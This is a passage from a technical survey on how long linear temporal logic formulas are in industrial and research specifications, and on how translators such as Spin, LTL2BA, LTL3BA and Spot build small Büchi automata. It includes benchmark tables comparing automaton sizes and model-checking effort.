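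Of the 245 requirements, 206 (84%) either fitted the patterns or defined data for use in them. Of the other 39, 25 failed because they required something to be possible, for instance that the driver can start the engine when the gear is in park, and not because of their length. LTL cannot express this, because an LTL formula applies to every execution and cannot require that some execution exists. Three new patterns in a different logic covered these cases and raised the share to 94%. Of the remaining 14 requirements, eight were too vague to formalise, five described the product's appearance, and one concerned other control units. A journal version, Post, Menzel, Hoenicke and colleagues' *Automotive behavioral requirements expressed in a specification pattern system* (2012), reached the same conclusion.

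The Bosch requirements never needed bounded existence or any of the five chain patterns, so some of the longest templates in the catalogue went unused. Some of Scania's requirements, however, had needed a chain pattern.

Deadlines matter more at Bosch than in the Lockheed Martin problems, and they are the clearest case in which ordinary industrial specifications become long in LTL. Patterns with time limits or timed possibilities occurred in all five Bosch projects, although their number was negligible in the one at the earliest stage of development. Post and colleagues give no overall percentage. *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Post and Hoenicke, 2012) formalizes a typical example: after a diagnostic request, the infrared lamps must be on within 10 seconds. In a real-time logic, this can be written as G(p → F≤10 q), which has size 5. In plain LTL it has size 34 if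 each step of the model lasts one second, and 3,004 if each step lasts 10 milliseconds.

The length of a requirement's formula also depends on who writes it. Post and colleagues had an experienced engineer and an outsider independently formalise 30 of the requirements. The two mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement). But they differed on a requirement that the system use the voltage reported over the data bus if the local measurement is missing. The outsider wrote a formula of the form G(a → b), of size 4. The engineer knew that the rule applies only when an error becomes active and the bus is working, which the text didn't mention, and wrote G((a ∧ e ∧ ¬o) → b), of size 9. Prose requirements leave out conditions that specialists take for granted, so formulas written by outsiders may be too short.

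| Collection | Requirements | Typical formula size | Longest formula size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberouter | 19 | 10 | 35 (property), 48 (assumption) |
| Lockheed Martin problems in FRET | 69 | 2 plus the condition (8 in the example) | 176 as a template, 9 when rewritten |
| Bosch, 2011 sample | 245 | 5 for a response with a deadline | unknown |

Post and Hoenicke obtained 16 sets of requirements from Bosch, each for one software component. The sets contained between 9 and 81 requirements, 497 in all. A conjunction of 81 requirements, each of size 5, would have size 485. This combined size matters for checks that need the whole set, such as a search for conflicts between requirements.

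### Research collections

Researchers who develop model checkers keep their own collections for comparing tools. BEEM, one of the larger ones, contained 57 models in 300 configurations (Pelánek, *BEEM*). Only its liveness properties are temporal formulas, written in LTL. Each safety property names a bad condition, and the tool checks whether the system can reach a state where that condition holds.

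*Web Portal for Benchmarking Explicit Model Checkers* (Pelánek, 2006) lists the typical properties of the models in BEEM. In mutual-exclusion algorithms, a waiting process eventually enters its critical section (G(wait → F critical), size 5). In leader-election algorithms, the processes eventually elect a leader (F leader, size 2). In controllers, a signal leads to a reaction, and in communication protocols, the receiver eventually gets a sent message. These are the short forms that dominated the 1999 survey, and many of the models are the same textbook algorithms, so BEEM provides little independent evidence. The ParaDiSe Laboratory, which hosted BEEM, has discontinued it but still offers the models for download.

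Pelánek also gives a reason to be careful with examples from research papers. He graded the experiments in 80 papers on model checking from 1994 to 2006 and found that half used only random inputs, toy models or a few simple models, with almost no improvement over time. The formulas in such papers are the ones researchers found convenient for a demonstration.

The LTL Store (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Sickert, *LTL Store*, 2018) collects LTL formulas from the literature and case studies and tracks which publications use them. Developers of LTL translators can use it to test their programs on the same formulas. Researchers may choose a test formula because it is hard to translate, so the longest entries are evidence about practice only if someone traces them to a real project.

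Bombardelli and colleagues assembled a larger library of about 3,000 problems from five earlier sources, including a study of an aircraft's wheel brakes. Each problem is a task for a tool, and in some the tool only has to check whether a formula can be true at all, so 3,000 is not the number of requirements that engineers wrote.

The library's logic allows arithmetic inside the propositions. One example in the paper, G(i = n → F(o = n + 1)), requires that an input equal to n eventually lead to an output of n + 1. The checking method replaces each comparison with a Boolean variable and adds the meaning of the comparisons to the model. The example then becomes the ordinary response formula of size 5, so its automaton is as small as for any other response requirement. However, the arithmetic makes the checking problem undecidable in general, a difficulty that formula size does not reflect.

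### Machine-generated formulas

The Model Checking Contest, an annual competition between verification tools, uses formulas that a program generates for each model. These formulas are useful for comparing tools and finding bugs in them, but they are not evidence of what engineers write. Their size depends on the generator's settings. For example, if the generator adds random operators until a formula has 30 symbols, the typical size will be 30.

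The number of large automata also depends on how often the generator picks "until" or nests operators, and on whether the organisers discard formulas that are too easy. Randomly chosen propositions also lack the natural connection that a request has to its answer. A translator's results on generated formulas therefore cannot show whether the worst case occurs in practice.

### What confidential specifications might change

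Most industrial properties are confidential, because assertions on a chip can reveal how it works and a car maker's requirements describe unreleased products. People outside these companies therefore don't know the average or maximum length of their formulas, or how many requirements the engineers gave up on because a tool could not handle them.

Like the 1999 survey, these collections probably make specifications look shorter than they are, because authors seldom publish their longest and hardest properties. The people who formalise requirements for a study also tend to know how to keep formulas compact. *Specifying Industrial System Requirements using Specification Patterns* notes that experts in formal methods formalised the requirements in earlier automotive studies, although Post and colleagues describe the person who did this in their study as a requirements engineer. Lockheed Martin's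 problems may make specifications look longer than they are, since the company designed them to be challenging, but most of their difficulty is in the numerical models.

This bias probably affects the longest formulas more than the typical ones. The router team, the aerospace researchers and the Bosch engineers worked separately on different kinds of systems, yet their ordinary requirements all have about 10 symbols or fewer when deadlines are written as numbers. The maximum lengths are much less certain, because a single unpublished requirement could be longer than any of them.

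The evidence is weakest for hardware, because the Liberouter properties are more than twenty years old and come from one project. Open-source chip projects such as OpenTitan publish their assertions with the code, so researchers could do a larger count. They would have to expand every cycle range and repetition before comparing the results with LTL formulas.

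## How LTL2BA and Spot build small automata

A formula of size 10 is not unusual in the industrial catalogues. Its automaton may have three states or a thousand, depending largely on the translator.

Take the response requirement under a fairness assumption: if process 1 keeps taking steps, every request is eventually answered. With a for "process 1 takes a step", p for a request and q for an answer, the formula is GF a → G(p → F q). A model checker translates the negation,

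GF a ∧ F(p ∧ G ¬q).

This formula has size 10, with four temporal operators and ten subformulas, so counting subsets of the subformulas gives a bound of 2^10 = 1,024 states. Gastin and Oddoux use the same formula, with different letters, to explain their 2001 translator LTL2BA in *Fast LTL to Büchi Automata Translation*. Their Büchi automaton for it has three states.

### The tableau method in Spin

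The translator in Spin, a popular model checker, follows a method that *Simple On-the-fly Automatic Verification of Linear Temporal Logic* (Gerth, Peled and colleagues, 1995) introduced to avoid unnecessary states. An earlier construction created a node for every consistent set of subformulas, so it produced exponentially many nodes for every formula. The 1995 method creates a node only when some run can reach it.

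The method is a tableau, which breaks a formula into simpler ones until only propositions are left. It separates what must hold now from what must hold next by using expansion laws like those for F and G, such as μ U ν ≡ ν ∨ (μ ∧ X(μ U ν)). Each node has a "now" set and a "next" set, which the algorithm fills as follows.

1. Take an unprocessed formula and record it under "now". If it is a proposition or a negated proposition and its opposite is already there, discard the node.
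2. If it is a conjunction, add both parts to the unprocessed formulas. If it is G μ, add μ to the unprocessed formulas and G μ to "next".
3. If it is a disjunction or an until-formula, split the node into two copies, one for each way to satisfy the formula. For μ U ν, one copy gets ν now, and the other gets μ now and μ U ν next.
4. When no unprocessed formulas are left, look for a finished node with the same two sets. If there is one, reuse it. Otherwise keep the new node and start a successor, whose unprocessed formulas are the "next" set.

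In the example, ψ stands for F(p ∧ G ¬q). GF a requires F a at every position, so either a holds now or F a moves to the next position. To satisfy ψ, the run picks out the unanswered request either now or later. These two choices together give four nodes. Once the run has picked out a request, only the choice about a remains, which gives two more nodes.

| Node | Propositions now | Formulas next |
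|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | GF a, F a, ψ |
| 2 | a | GF a, ψ |
| 3 | p, ¬q | GF a, F a, G ¬q |
| 4 | a, p, ¬q | GF a, G ¬q |
| 5 | ¬q | GF a, F a, G ¬q |
| 6 | a, ¬q | GF a, G ¬q |

The basic algorithm produces ten nodes instead of six. At the first position, the "now" set also contains the whole formula, GF a ∧ ψ, which never appears again. Nodes 1 to 4 therefore exist both with and without this entry, and step 4 does not treat the copies as equal. Gerth and colleagues suggest dropping a conjunction once its two parts are on record, unless it is the right-hand side of an until-formula. This reduces the example to six nodes.

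The result is a generalised Büchi automaton with one acceptance condition for each until-formula. For F a, a run must keep returning to at least one of the nodes where a holds or F a is not pending, here nodes 2, 4 and 6. For ψ, it must keep returning to at least one of nodes 3 to 6. Adding a counter that tracks which condition comes next turns this into an ordinary Büchi automaton with at most 12 states.

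Six nodes are still more than necessary. Nodes 1 and 2 have the same successors, namely nodes 1 to 4, and the other four nodes all lead to nodes 5 and 6. The algorithm keeps them apart for two reasons:

- The propositions belong to the node. Nodes 3 and 5 have the same "next" set but cannot merge, because one requires p and the other does not.
- The algorithm compares formulas by their text. Next to GF a, the formula F a adds nothing, but a set that contains both counts as different from a set with GF a alone.

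The tableau also misses contradictions between larger formulas, because it checks only propositions. No sequence satisfies ¬(FF p ↔ F p), so an automaton with one state and no accepting run would be enough, but the 1995 implementation built 22 nodes for this formula.

### LTL2BA: alternating automata first

Like Vardi's construction, LTL2BA takes a detour through an alternating automaton, which follows several continuations at once. Its states are the subformulas whose main operator is not "and" or "or", so there are never more of them than symbols in the formula. After LTL2BA removes those that no run can reach, the example has four:

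- GF a continues as GF a on a letter with a. On any letter, it may also continue as GF a and F a together.
- F a ends on a letter with a. On any letter, it may also continue as F a.
- ψ continues as G ¬q on a letter with p and without q. On any letter, it may also continue as ψ.
- G ¬q continues as G ¬q on a letter without q, and has no other move.

Every move leads from a formula to itself or to one of its subformulas, so the automaton's only loops are from a state to itself. Such an automaton is called "very weak". Each branch of a run eventually stays in one state forever, and the run fails only if that state is an until-formula, such as F a, whose goal is never met.

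The next stage turns the alternating automaton into a generalised Büchi automaton, whose states are sets of alternating states. For a very weak automaton, one acceptance mark per until-formula can replace the second set in Vardi's pairs. A transition carries the mark for F a if it fulfils F a or if the next set doesn't contain F a. With n alternating states, the bound on the number of Büchi states falls from 2^n · 2^n to 2^n, or from 256 to 16 in the example.

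Only four of these 16 sets are reachable: {GF a, ψ}, {GF a, F a, ψ}, {GF a, G ¬q} and {GF a, F a, G ¬q}. They are the four different "next" sets of the tableau. LTL2BA puts letters and marks on transitions, so nodes 3 and 5 don't need separate states. LTL2BA then merges states with identical outgoing transitions. Adding F a to a set that contains GF a doesn't change these transitions, so two states remain. In state A, the run has not yet picked out an unanswered request. In state B it has, and q must stay false.

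LTL2BA uses three simplifications after every stage, and repeats them until nothing changes. It removes unreachable states, merges states with the same outgoing transitions, and deletes a transition if another one to the same place allows at least the same letters and carries at least the same marks. (For alternating automata, the other transition may also lead to fewer obligations.)

The last stage, degeneralisation, replaces the marks with accepting states. With m marks, it makes m + 1 copies of the automaton, called levels 0 to m. A run moves up a level when it takes a transition with the next mark in a fixed order, and it can jump several levels if the transition carries several marks. States on level m are accepting, and from there the count starts again. The example has two states and two marks, so the result has at most six states. Only three are reachable if the mark for ψ comes first,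 namely A on level 0 and B on levels 1 and 2. In the opposite order, A would also need a second copy to record that a has already occurred, making four states.

### Where the exponential enters

In LTL2BA's translation, as in Vardi's construction, the number of states can grow exponentially only at the stage where sets of the alternating automaton's states become single states. *Verifying the LTL Translation via Very Weak Alternating Automata* (Jantsch and Norrish, 2018), a machine-checked proof of LTL2BA's translation, makes the same point.

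The fairness example shows how this happens and how simplification can prevent it. If n processes must keep taking steps instead of one, the formula begins GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₙ. The alternating automaton has 2n + 2 states. Each F aᵢ can be pending or not, independently of the others, so the generalised automaton has 2^(n+1) states before simplification and two afterwards. For ten processes, these numbers are 22, 2,048 and 2, and the final Büchi automaton needs at most 12 states.

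LTL2BA never stores all 2,048 states because it simplifies the automaton during construction, immediately merging each new state with any existing state that matches it. In Gastin and Oddoux's tests, Spin produced the same final automata but first had to build much larger ones, and it could hardly finish with five or more fairness conditions. A translator may therefore be unable to build an automaton even when its final form is small.

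Even with this improvement, LTL2BA's running time stayed exponential in n. The two remaining states have many edges because each combination of the marks needs its own edge. State A has 2^n loops, 2^n edges go from A to B, and B has 2^n loops, which makes 3,072 edges for ten processes.

### What LTL3BA adds

LTL3BA keeps the three stages of LTL2BA and modifies each one. In *LTL to Büchi Automata Translation*, Babiak, Křetínský and colleagues define "alternating formulas" (a name unrelated to alternating automata), such as GF a, in which every branch of the syntax tree contains both an F and a G, apart from some branches on the left of an until. Adding or removing any finite number of steps at the beginning of an execution doesn't change whether such a formula holds. An alternating formula γ is therefore equivalent to X γ, to F γ and to G γ, so LTL3BA can delete the extra operator before translating.

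LTL3BA can also suspend an alternating formula, carrying it along unchanged until it needs to be checked. In the example, no accepting run can wait forever to pick out a request, so there is no need to track whether process 1 is taking steps during the wait. LTL3BA therefore starts checking GF a only after the request. State A then needs two edges instead of four, and with n fairness conditions it still needs only two instead of 2^(n+1).

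The other changes reduce nondeterminism. In LTL2BA's alternating automaton, GF a has one move on letters with a and another on any letter, so the automaton has a choice on letters with a. The second move leads to the same obligations plus F a, which is never an advantage. LTL3BA removes the choice by restricting the second move to letters without a. This matters because the product with the system has to follow every choice. Babiak and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the number of states with a nondeterministic choice affects the later steps of model checking more than the total number of states does.

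Some nondeterministic choices have to remain, because no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the example formula. Here, the right time to leave state A depends on the part of the sequence that has not been read yet.

### How Spot rewrites formulas

Spot's translator begins by simplifying the formula. Its list of rewriting rules is long, and two of them show what such rules can save.

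- FF a becomes F a. Translated literally, FF a gives three states: one waits for F a to start, one waits for a, and one has finished. F a needs only the last two.
- (a U b) ∨ G a becomes a W b, the "weak until". The original formula gives four states, because the automaton must guess at the start whether b will ever come. It needs an initial state, one state for each guess, and one for "b has come". For a W b, it can stay in one state as long as a holds and move to a second one when b arrives, so two states are enough.

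The intermediate form a U (b ∨ G a), which Dwyer and colleagues used in an early version of their pattern templates, translates to an automaton with three states. The same requirement can therefore produce two, three or four states depending on how someone writes it, unless the translator detects that the forms are equivalent.

Some rewriting rules do more than shorten the formula, and a rule that helps one translator can harm another. Somenzi and Bloem, who wrote an earlier translator, proposed replacing F(φ ∧ GF χ) by F φ ∧ GF χ. Spot used this rule but later dropped it. With the original formula, the automaton can ignore χ until φ holds, but with the rewritten one it has to track both from the first step, much as in the LTL3BA example before suspension.

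### Spot's tableau with decision diagrams

The core of Spot is a tableau method that Jean-Michel Couvreur published in 1999. The method also separates "now" from "next", but uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs) for the bookkeeping. A BDD represents a Boolean function as a graph. For a fixed order of the variables, equivalent functions have the same graph, so a program can compare them immediately.

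Spot computes one BDD for each state, which describes all its outgoing transitions. The variables stand for propositions that hold now, formulas that must hold next (written N here) and promises (written P). A promise P[a] records that a run has postponed a and still owes it. For the example's initial state, the rules give

(a ∨ P[a]) ∧ N[GF a] ∧ ((p ∧ ¬q ∧ N[G ¬q]) ∨ (N[ψ] ∧ P[ψ])).

The next state is thus either GF a ∧ G ¬q or GF a ∧ ψ, which is the initial state again. For GF a ∧ G ¬q, the function is

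(a ∨ P[a]) ∧ N[GF a] ∧ ¬q ∧ N[G ¬q],

and the only possible next state is the same one. The construction stops with two states, and never creates the four that LTL2BA has to merge. F a does not appear as a separate formula because a special rule for G leaves it out: GF a will require it again at the next position anyway. Without this rule, Spot would still notice that GF a and GF a ∧ F a have the same BDD, and would treat them as one state.

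The translation then turns each promise into an acceptance mark and puts it on every transition that does not carry the promise. If every transition in a run carries the promise of *a* from some point on, none of them has the mark for *a*, so the automaton rejects the run.

Spot can also read the BDD letter by letter to avoid unnecessary choices. On a letter where a is true, it drops the version of the transition that postpones a. Duret-Lutz found that, for 92 formulas from the literature, this left the number of product states almost unchanged but removed 40% of the transitions.

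Spot then cleans up the automaton by deleting states from which no run can reach an accepting loop and removing marks that have no effect. In the example, no accepting run stays in the initial state forever, so the marks on its loops have no effect. In the other state, every transition carries the mark for ψ, so that mark has no effect either. One mark remains, and degeneralisation gives three states regardless of the original order of the marks.

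| Construction for GF a ∧ F(p ∧ G ¬q) | States |
|---|---|
| Bound from counting sets of subformulas | 1,024 |
| Tableau of Gerth and colleagues, basic form | 10 |
| The same tableau without the redundant record | 6 |
| LTL2BA, alternating automaton | 4 |
| LTL2BA, generalised automaton | 4, then 2 after merging |
| LTL2BA, ordinary Büchi automaton | 3 |
| Spot, generalised automaton | 2 |
| Spot, ordinary Büchi automaton | 3 |

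The order of the marks matters more for other formulas. With m marks there are m! orders and m + 1 possible starting levels, and each combination can leave different states unreachable. Duret-Lutz considered degeneralisation a weak point of Spot 1.0, partly because model checkers built on Spot usually work directly with the generalised automaton.

### Merging states by simulation

Comparing outgoing transitions misses some equivalent states. Suppose states s and t each have a self-loop on a and a transition to the same third state on b. They accept the same sequences, but their transitions differ because one loop leads to s and the other to t.

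Spot solves this with simulation. State t simulates state s if, for every transition from s, t has a transition on the same letter, with at least the same marks, to a state that simulates the destination of the transition from s. Here s and t simulate each other, so Spot merges them. If only t simulates s, a transition to s is superfluous whenever its source also has a transition to t on the same letter with at least the same marks. Spot also applies simulation in reverse, comparing how runs can reach each state, and alternates the two methods until the automaton stops shrinking.

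A program can compute simulation in polynomial time, but simulation misses some pairs of equivalent states. Suppose that states s and t accept the same sequences. On reading a, s moves either to a state that can only read b next or to one that can only read c, while t can move to a state that can read either. Whichever move s makes, t can then read a letter that s cannot, so s does not simulate t and the two states stay separate.

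### Exact minimisation for some properties

Spot can do better than approximate for obligations, which are Boolean combinations of properties that a finite prefix can refute and properties that a finite prefix can confirm. (Here the term means a class of formulas, not the pending formulas in a state.) G ¬(c1 ∧ c2), the rule against printing at the same time, is an obligation, while G(p → F q) and the fairness example are not. Obligations are common in practice. Of 55 pattern formulas from Dwyer and colleagues that Duret-Lutz examined, 40 are in this class.

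Every obligation has a deterministic Büchi automaton that is "weak", meaning that the loops within any strongly connected component are either all accepting or all rejecting. These automata behave much like automata for finite words, and an efficient algorithm finds the smallest one. Spot can try this without knowing in advance whether a formula is an obligation. It builds the deterministic automaton, minimises it, and checks that the result accepts the same sequences as the original. If the check fails, Spot uses simulation instead.

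A nondeterministic automaton can be smaller than the smallest deterministic one for the same formula. The formula G p₁ ∨ … ∨ G pₙ says that at least one of n propositions holds forever. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which one and needs n + 1 states. A deterministic automaton must track which propositions have held at every step so far, and needs 2^n − 1. For ten propositions, that is 11 states against 1,023. Spot 1.0 therefore has two settings. With "deterministic", it returns the minimised deterministic automaton whenever there is one. With "small", it also computes a simulation-reduced automaton and returns the smaller of the two.

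### Recent versions of Spot

Spot is still under active development, and *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) describes it as a mature tool that researchers routinely use inside other verification software. Later versions can also produce automata with more general acceptance conditions, which combine "infinitely often" and "only finitely often" with "and" and "or". Blahoudek, Major and Strejček (2020), in *LTL to Self-Loop Alternating Automata with Generic Acceptance and Back*, give the example F(G a ∨ GF b), which holds if a is false only finitely often or b is true infinitely often. One state is enough for this formula if its loops carry one mark for "a is false" and another for "b is true". Searching for an accepting cycle is more complicated with these conditions, but they report that the smaller automata often make up for this.

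Couvreur's method remains the core translation for nondeterministic automata in Spot's 2026 releases. These releases extend it to accept formulas of the form "there is a sequence of truth values for x such that φ holds", eliminating x during the translation. The release notes for version 2.15 (Spot, April 2026) also describe a much faster translation of obligations, but only into deterministic automata.

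Version 2.16 followed in September. According to the notes from Spot (2026), other programs can now run Couvreur's translation on the fly, creating states only as they need them. Gerth and colleagues had proposed this for their own tableau in 1995. Spot uses the on-the-fly translation to test whether any sequence satisfies a formula, which may not require the whole automaton. The release also adds an optional rewriting step that passes known facts down through a formula and can, for example, turn a ∧ (a → F b) into a ∧ F b. It also raises the largest number allowed in a bounded operator from 254 to 65,534, so formulas with long deadlines can be written more briefly, though their automata are no smaller.

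### Why no translator always finds the smallest automaton

All these techniques make automata smaller, but they don't guarantee the smallest possible one because finding the smallest automaton for a formula is PSPACE-hard. This makes it at least as hard as LTL model checking.

The proof is short. Take any formula φ and a proposition c that does not occur in it, and consider

φ ∧ c ∧ X G ¬c.

If no sequence satisfies φ, none satisfies the longer formula either, and a one-state automaton with no accepting run is enough. If some sequence satisfies φ, the automaton must accept a sequence in which c is true at the first position and false from then on. A one-state automaton could take its first transition twice and wrongly accept a sequence in which c is true at the first two positions, so at least two states are needed.

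A program that found the smallest automaton would therefore show whether φ is satisfiable. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is valid (true of every sequence), and Gerth and colleagues note that validity in LTL is PSPACE-complete. Even deciding whether one state is enough is therefore PSPACE-hard. Building an automaton and then minimising it doesn't avoid this, because minimising nondeterministic Büchi automata is also PSPACE-hard.

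For small automata, an exhaustive search can still succeed. One method uses a solver for Boolean formulas to look for an equivalent automaton with fewer states, but Babiak and colleagues say its long running time limits its use. The Büchi Store project instead keeps a database of the best known automata for common formulas. Duret-Lutz supports the idea but doubts that a single automaton can be best for every use. The automaton with the fewest states may be less deterministic than a slightly larger one, and then lead to a larger product with the system.

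## Measured automaton sizes on formulas from the literature

In a 2014 article on Spot, Duret-Lutz benchmarked eight translators on 92 formulas from the research literature. Of these, 55 are the pattern templates of Dwyer and colleagues, in all five scopes and with several versions of the chain patterns. Another 25 come from Somenzi and Bloem and 12 from Etessami and Holzmann, two teams that worked on translators and used the formulas as test cases. Duret-Lutz also translated the negation of each formula, for 184 formulas in all, and gave each translator ten minutes per formula.

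| Translator | Formulas translated | Total states | Mean states per formula (calculated) | Product states per system state (calculated) | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBT (generalised automata) | 184 | 8,415 | 45.7 | 38.7 | 1.6 |
| Spin | 173 | 2,166 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 964 |
| Wring (generalised automata) | 181 | 1,476 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 32 |
| Modella | 183 | 1,312 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 31 |
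| LTL2BA | 184 | 1,017 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| LTL2NBA | 184 | 952 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 19 |
| LTL3BA | 184 | 812 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Spot | 184 | 678 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The two columns marked "calculated" come from simple arithmetic on Duret-Lutz's totals. The rows for LTL3BA and Spot use the settings that gave the fewest states.

Spin's mean leaves out the 11 formulas it failed to translate. Translating them required more than the computer's 8 GB of memory, so they would probably have raised the mean considerably. Wring's total is slightly too high because Duret-Lutz had to add an artificial initial state to each of its automata to make them comparable with the others.

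The benchmark also tested whether the automata were correct. No sequence can satisfy both a formula and its negation, so if the automata for the two accept a common sequence, at least one of them is wrong. This test found an incorrect automaton from Modella, which the totals exclude. LRDE's *Spot 1.0 benchmarks*, a web page from Duret-Lutz's laboratory, gives the formulas and the exact commands, so anyone can repeat the experiment with other translators. The page also reports that the tested version of Spin sometimes produced larger automata than necessary because it treated an expression such as "a or true" as a single proposition.

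### How much of the size comes from the translator

LBT implements the 1995 tableau method with almost no simplification. Its automata had 12 times as many states as Spot's for the same 184 formulas, so most of those states were unnecessary. Even for the very simple formula F p, LBT's automaton has four states, while Spin's and Spot's have two, according to an example in the documentation of *ltlcross*, the Spot tool that collects these statistics.

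Translators other than Spin handled all 11 formulas without difficulty, and LTL2BA translated the whole set in under a second. Anyone who looked only at LBT's output would have concluded that ordinary LTL formulas produce large automata, and Spin's failures could have given the same impression.

Converting Spot's generalised automata to ordinary ones increased the total number of states only from 636 to 678. The generalised automata had 198 acceptance marks between them, so most needed only one mark and required little conversion.

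The number of transitions varied even more than the number of states. LBT's automata had 884,155 transitions, 84 times as many as Spot's 10,517. Spot's smaller automata were also deterministic more often, in 134 of the 184 cases, compared with 11 for LTL2BA.

Spot's advantage in the totals is spread across many formulas. Duret-Lutz also compared the translators in pairs on 182 of the formulas, counting an automaton as bigger if it had more states, or the same number of states and more transitions. LTL2BA produced a bigger automaton than Spot for 159 formulas, and a smaller one for 7. Spot used more states than another tool for only one formula, by one state.

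### Products with random systems

For each formula, Duret-Lutz generated a random system with 200 states and combined it with each translator's automaton. With Spot's automata, the product averaged 3.6 states per system state, or 97% of the maximum. The products reached 96% of the maximum with LTL2BA, 85% with LBT and 66% with Spin. In these experiments, the size of the product therefore grew almost in proportion to the size of the automaton, at least with the better translators.

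Random systems probably exaggerate this effect. With Spot's automata, each product state had about 18 outgoing transitions, so the search could reach almost every combination of system state and automaton state. A real protocol usually has only a few possible next steps, and its propositions change in a regular order. Duret-Lutz warns that random systems are not real models and that model checkers can avoid building the whole product.

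### Random formulas have larger automata

The formulas in the benchmark have smaller automata than random formulas do. Babiak and colleagues ran the same version of LTL2BA on 100 random formulas of length 15 to 20 and their negations, and the automata averaged 10.6 states. For 500 random formulas of length 15 to 30 and their negations, the average was 24.6. Spot 0.7.1, an older version than the one in the 2014 benchmark, averaged 7.8 and 14.7 states on the two sets.

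LTL2BA's automata for the literature formulas had a mean size of only 5.5. Formula length alone does not explain this, since more than half of the 55 pattern formulas have size 15 or more. A pattern formula usually describes a sequence of stages, which an automaton can follow with one state per stage, whereas a random formula combines unrelated conditions.

### The largest automata

A few automata could be very large even though the mean is 3.7 states. *Result tables from the LTL-NBW-Minimizer* (2010) lists automaton sizes for individual formulas from the same three sources. The tables come from an experiment in finding smaller automata and do not include the name of the translator that produced the original ones. Without two formulas that are negations of others, the list has 92 formulas, as does Duret-Lutz's benchmark. The automata for these and their negations have 827 states in total,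 which is between the totals for LTL2BA and Spot 1.0.

| States | 55 pattern formulas | Their negations | All 184 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 7 | 7 | 41 |
| 3–5 | 25 | 40 | 102 |
| 6–10 | 18 | 6 | 31 |
| 11–14 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 28 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The median automaton has 4 states, and 174 of the 184 automata (95%) have at most 10. The largest has 28, so all 11 formulas that exhausted Spin's memory have automata with 28 states or fewer.

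The column of negations matters most for model checking, because the model checker translates the negation of the requirement into an automaton. The automata for the negated patterns have a median of 4 states and a maximum of 14.

The 28-state automaton is for a response chain with the scope "after Q until R". Within that part of the execution, P must follow whenever S and later T occur. The formula has size 39 and 19 different subformulas, so counting subsets gives a bound of 2^19 = 524,288 states. Its negation needs only five states, because an automaton for the negation can guess which interval and which pair of events violate the requirement and follow only those, whereas an automaton for the formula itself has to keep track of every pair. Even 28 states may be more than necessary. Searches for automata with 8 to 27 states all ran out of time or memory, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt.

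A much shorter formula in the tables, G(p → (q U (G r ∨ G s))) from Etessami and Holzmann, has size 10, and its negation has a larger automaton, with 10 states.

Seven of the ten automata with more than 10 states come from response chains, or their negations, with a scope other than global. Dwyer and colleagues surveyed 555 specifications and found eight response chains, all with global scope. The other three automata come from formulas that Somenzi and Bloem or Etessami and Holzmann used as test cases.

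### Weighting the patterns by use

The benchmark includes each template once, however often people use it. Chain patterns account for 25 of the 55 templates but only 9 of the 555 specifications in the 1999 survey. Three templates, global response, universality and absence, cover 392 of the specifications (71%), and the negation of each has a two-state automaton in the 2010 tables.

Combining the tables with the survey's counts gives an estimate for all 511 specifications that matched a pattern. If each specification matched its template exactly, the automata for 434 of the negations (85%) would have at most two states. The mean would be 2.2 states, compared with 4.3 when each template counts once. The largest automaton would have eight states, for the negation of the elevator requirement that allows at most two arrivals.

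The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The specifications follow their templates.** Replacing P with a Boolean condition changes the labels on the edges but adds no states. However, the survey's 49 variants of the response pattern need three states instead of two, which raises the mean to about 2.3.
- **The specifications are in LTL.** Many were in other languages, such as CTL, and the estimate uses the LTL template for the same pattern and scope.
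- **The model checker handles each specification separately and without extra assumptions.** The response requirement with one fairness assumption already needs three states instead of two, and a long list of assumptions can add many more.
- **The 44 specifications without a match are left out.** Their automata could be much larger. If each needed 100 states, the mean over all 555 would rise to about 10.

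The last assumption is the most serious. The estimate is good evidence that the typical specification in the survey had a tiny automaton, and only very large errors would change that. It provides no evidence about the unusual specifications, where an exponential increase is most likely.

### Whether smaller automata make checking faster

A smaller automaton is useful mainly if it saves time or memory in the search that follows. Blahoudek, Duret-Lutz and colleagues (2014) tested this with Spin in *Is There a Best Büchi Automaton for Explicit Model Checking?*, using 838 tasks, each a model paired with a formula. They took 769 tasks from the BEEM collection and created the other 69 by writing three more formulas for the mutual-exclusion models. For every task, they translated the negated formula with five translators in eight settings and ran the same version of Spin with each automaton.

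Nearly all translations of the BEEM formulas took less than 0.1 seconds. The one exception was a formula that took Spin's own translator a couple of seconds. There was therefore no sign of exponential growth at this stage.

Spin finished 823 of the tasks with at least two of the automata. For each task, Blahoudek and colleagues divided the largest number of transitions that Spin visited by the smallest. They used transitions instead of running time because other users of the server distorted the times by a factor of three or more.

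| Tasks | Number | Median ratio, transitions visited | Median ratio, product states stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model violates the formula | 731 | 5.67 | 4.9 |
| The model satisfies the formula | 92 | 1.4 | 1.37 |

The choice of automaton made some difference in 96% of the tasks. When the model satisfied the formula, so that Spin had to complete its search, the worst automaton typically required only 40% more work than the best. In extreme cases, the ratio of worst to best exceeded a million, both when the model satisfied the formula and when it did not.

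The larger ratio for violated formulas is partly due to chance. Spin stops at the first counterexample, and the order of the automaton's transitions affects which part of the product it searches first. With a slightly different automaton, Spin can find an error almost immediately or first search a large part of the product that contains none.

These ratios show how much the choice of automaton matters, but not that the automaton with the fewest states is the best choice. Blahoudek and colleagues found clear counterexamples to that idea. In one, they checked Peterson's algorithm with four processes against the requirement that a process which is in its critical section infinitely often also leaves it infinitely often. With a for "in the critical section" and b for "leaves it", the negation is ¬(GF a → GF b). Four of the translators produced automata with three states each:

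| Translator | Automaton states | Product states stored | Transitions visited | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | 3 | 848,641 | 2.9 million | 2.3 |
| LTL2BA | 3 | 1,577,440 | 7.7 million | 6.0 |
| Spin | 3 | 1,577,846 | 7.7 million | 6.0 |
| LTL3BA | 3 | 2,299,250 | 15.6 million | 12.1 |

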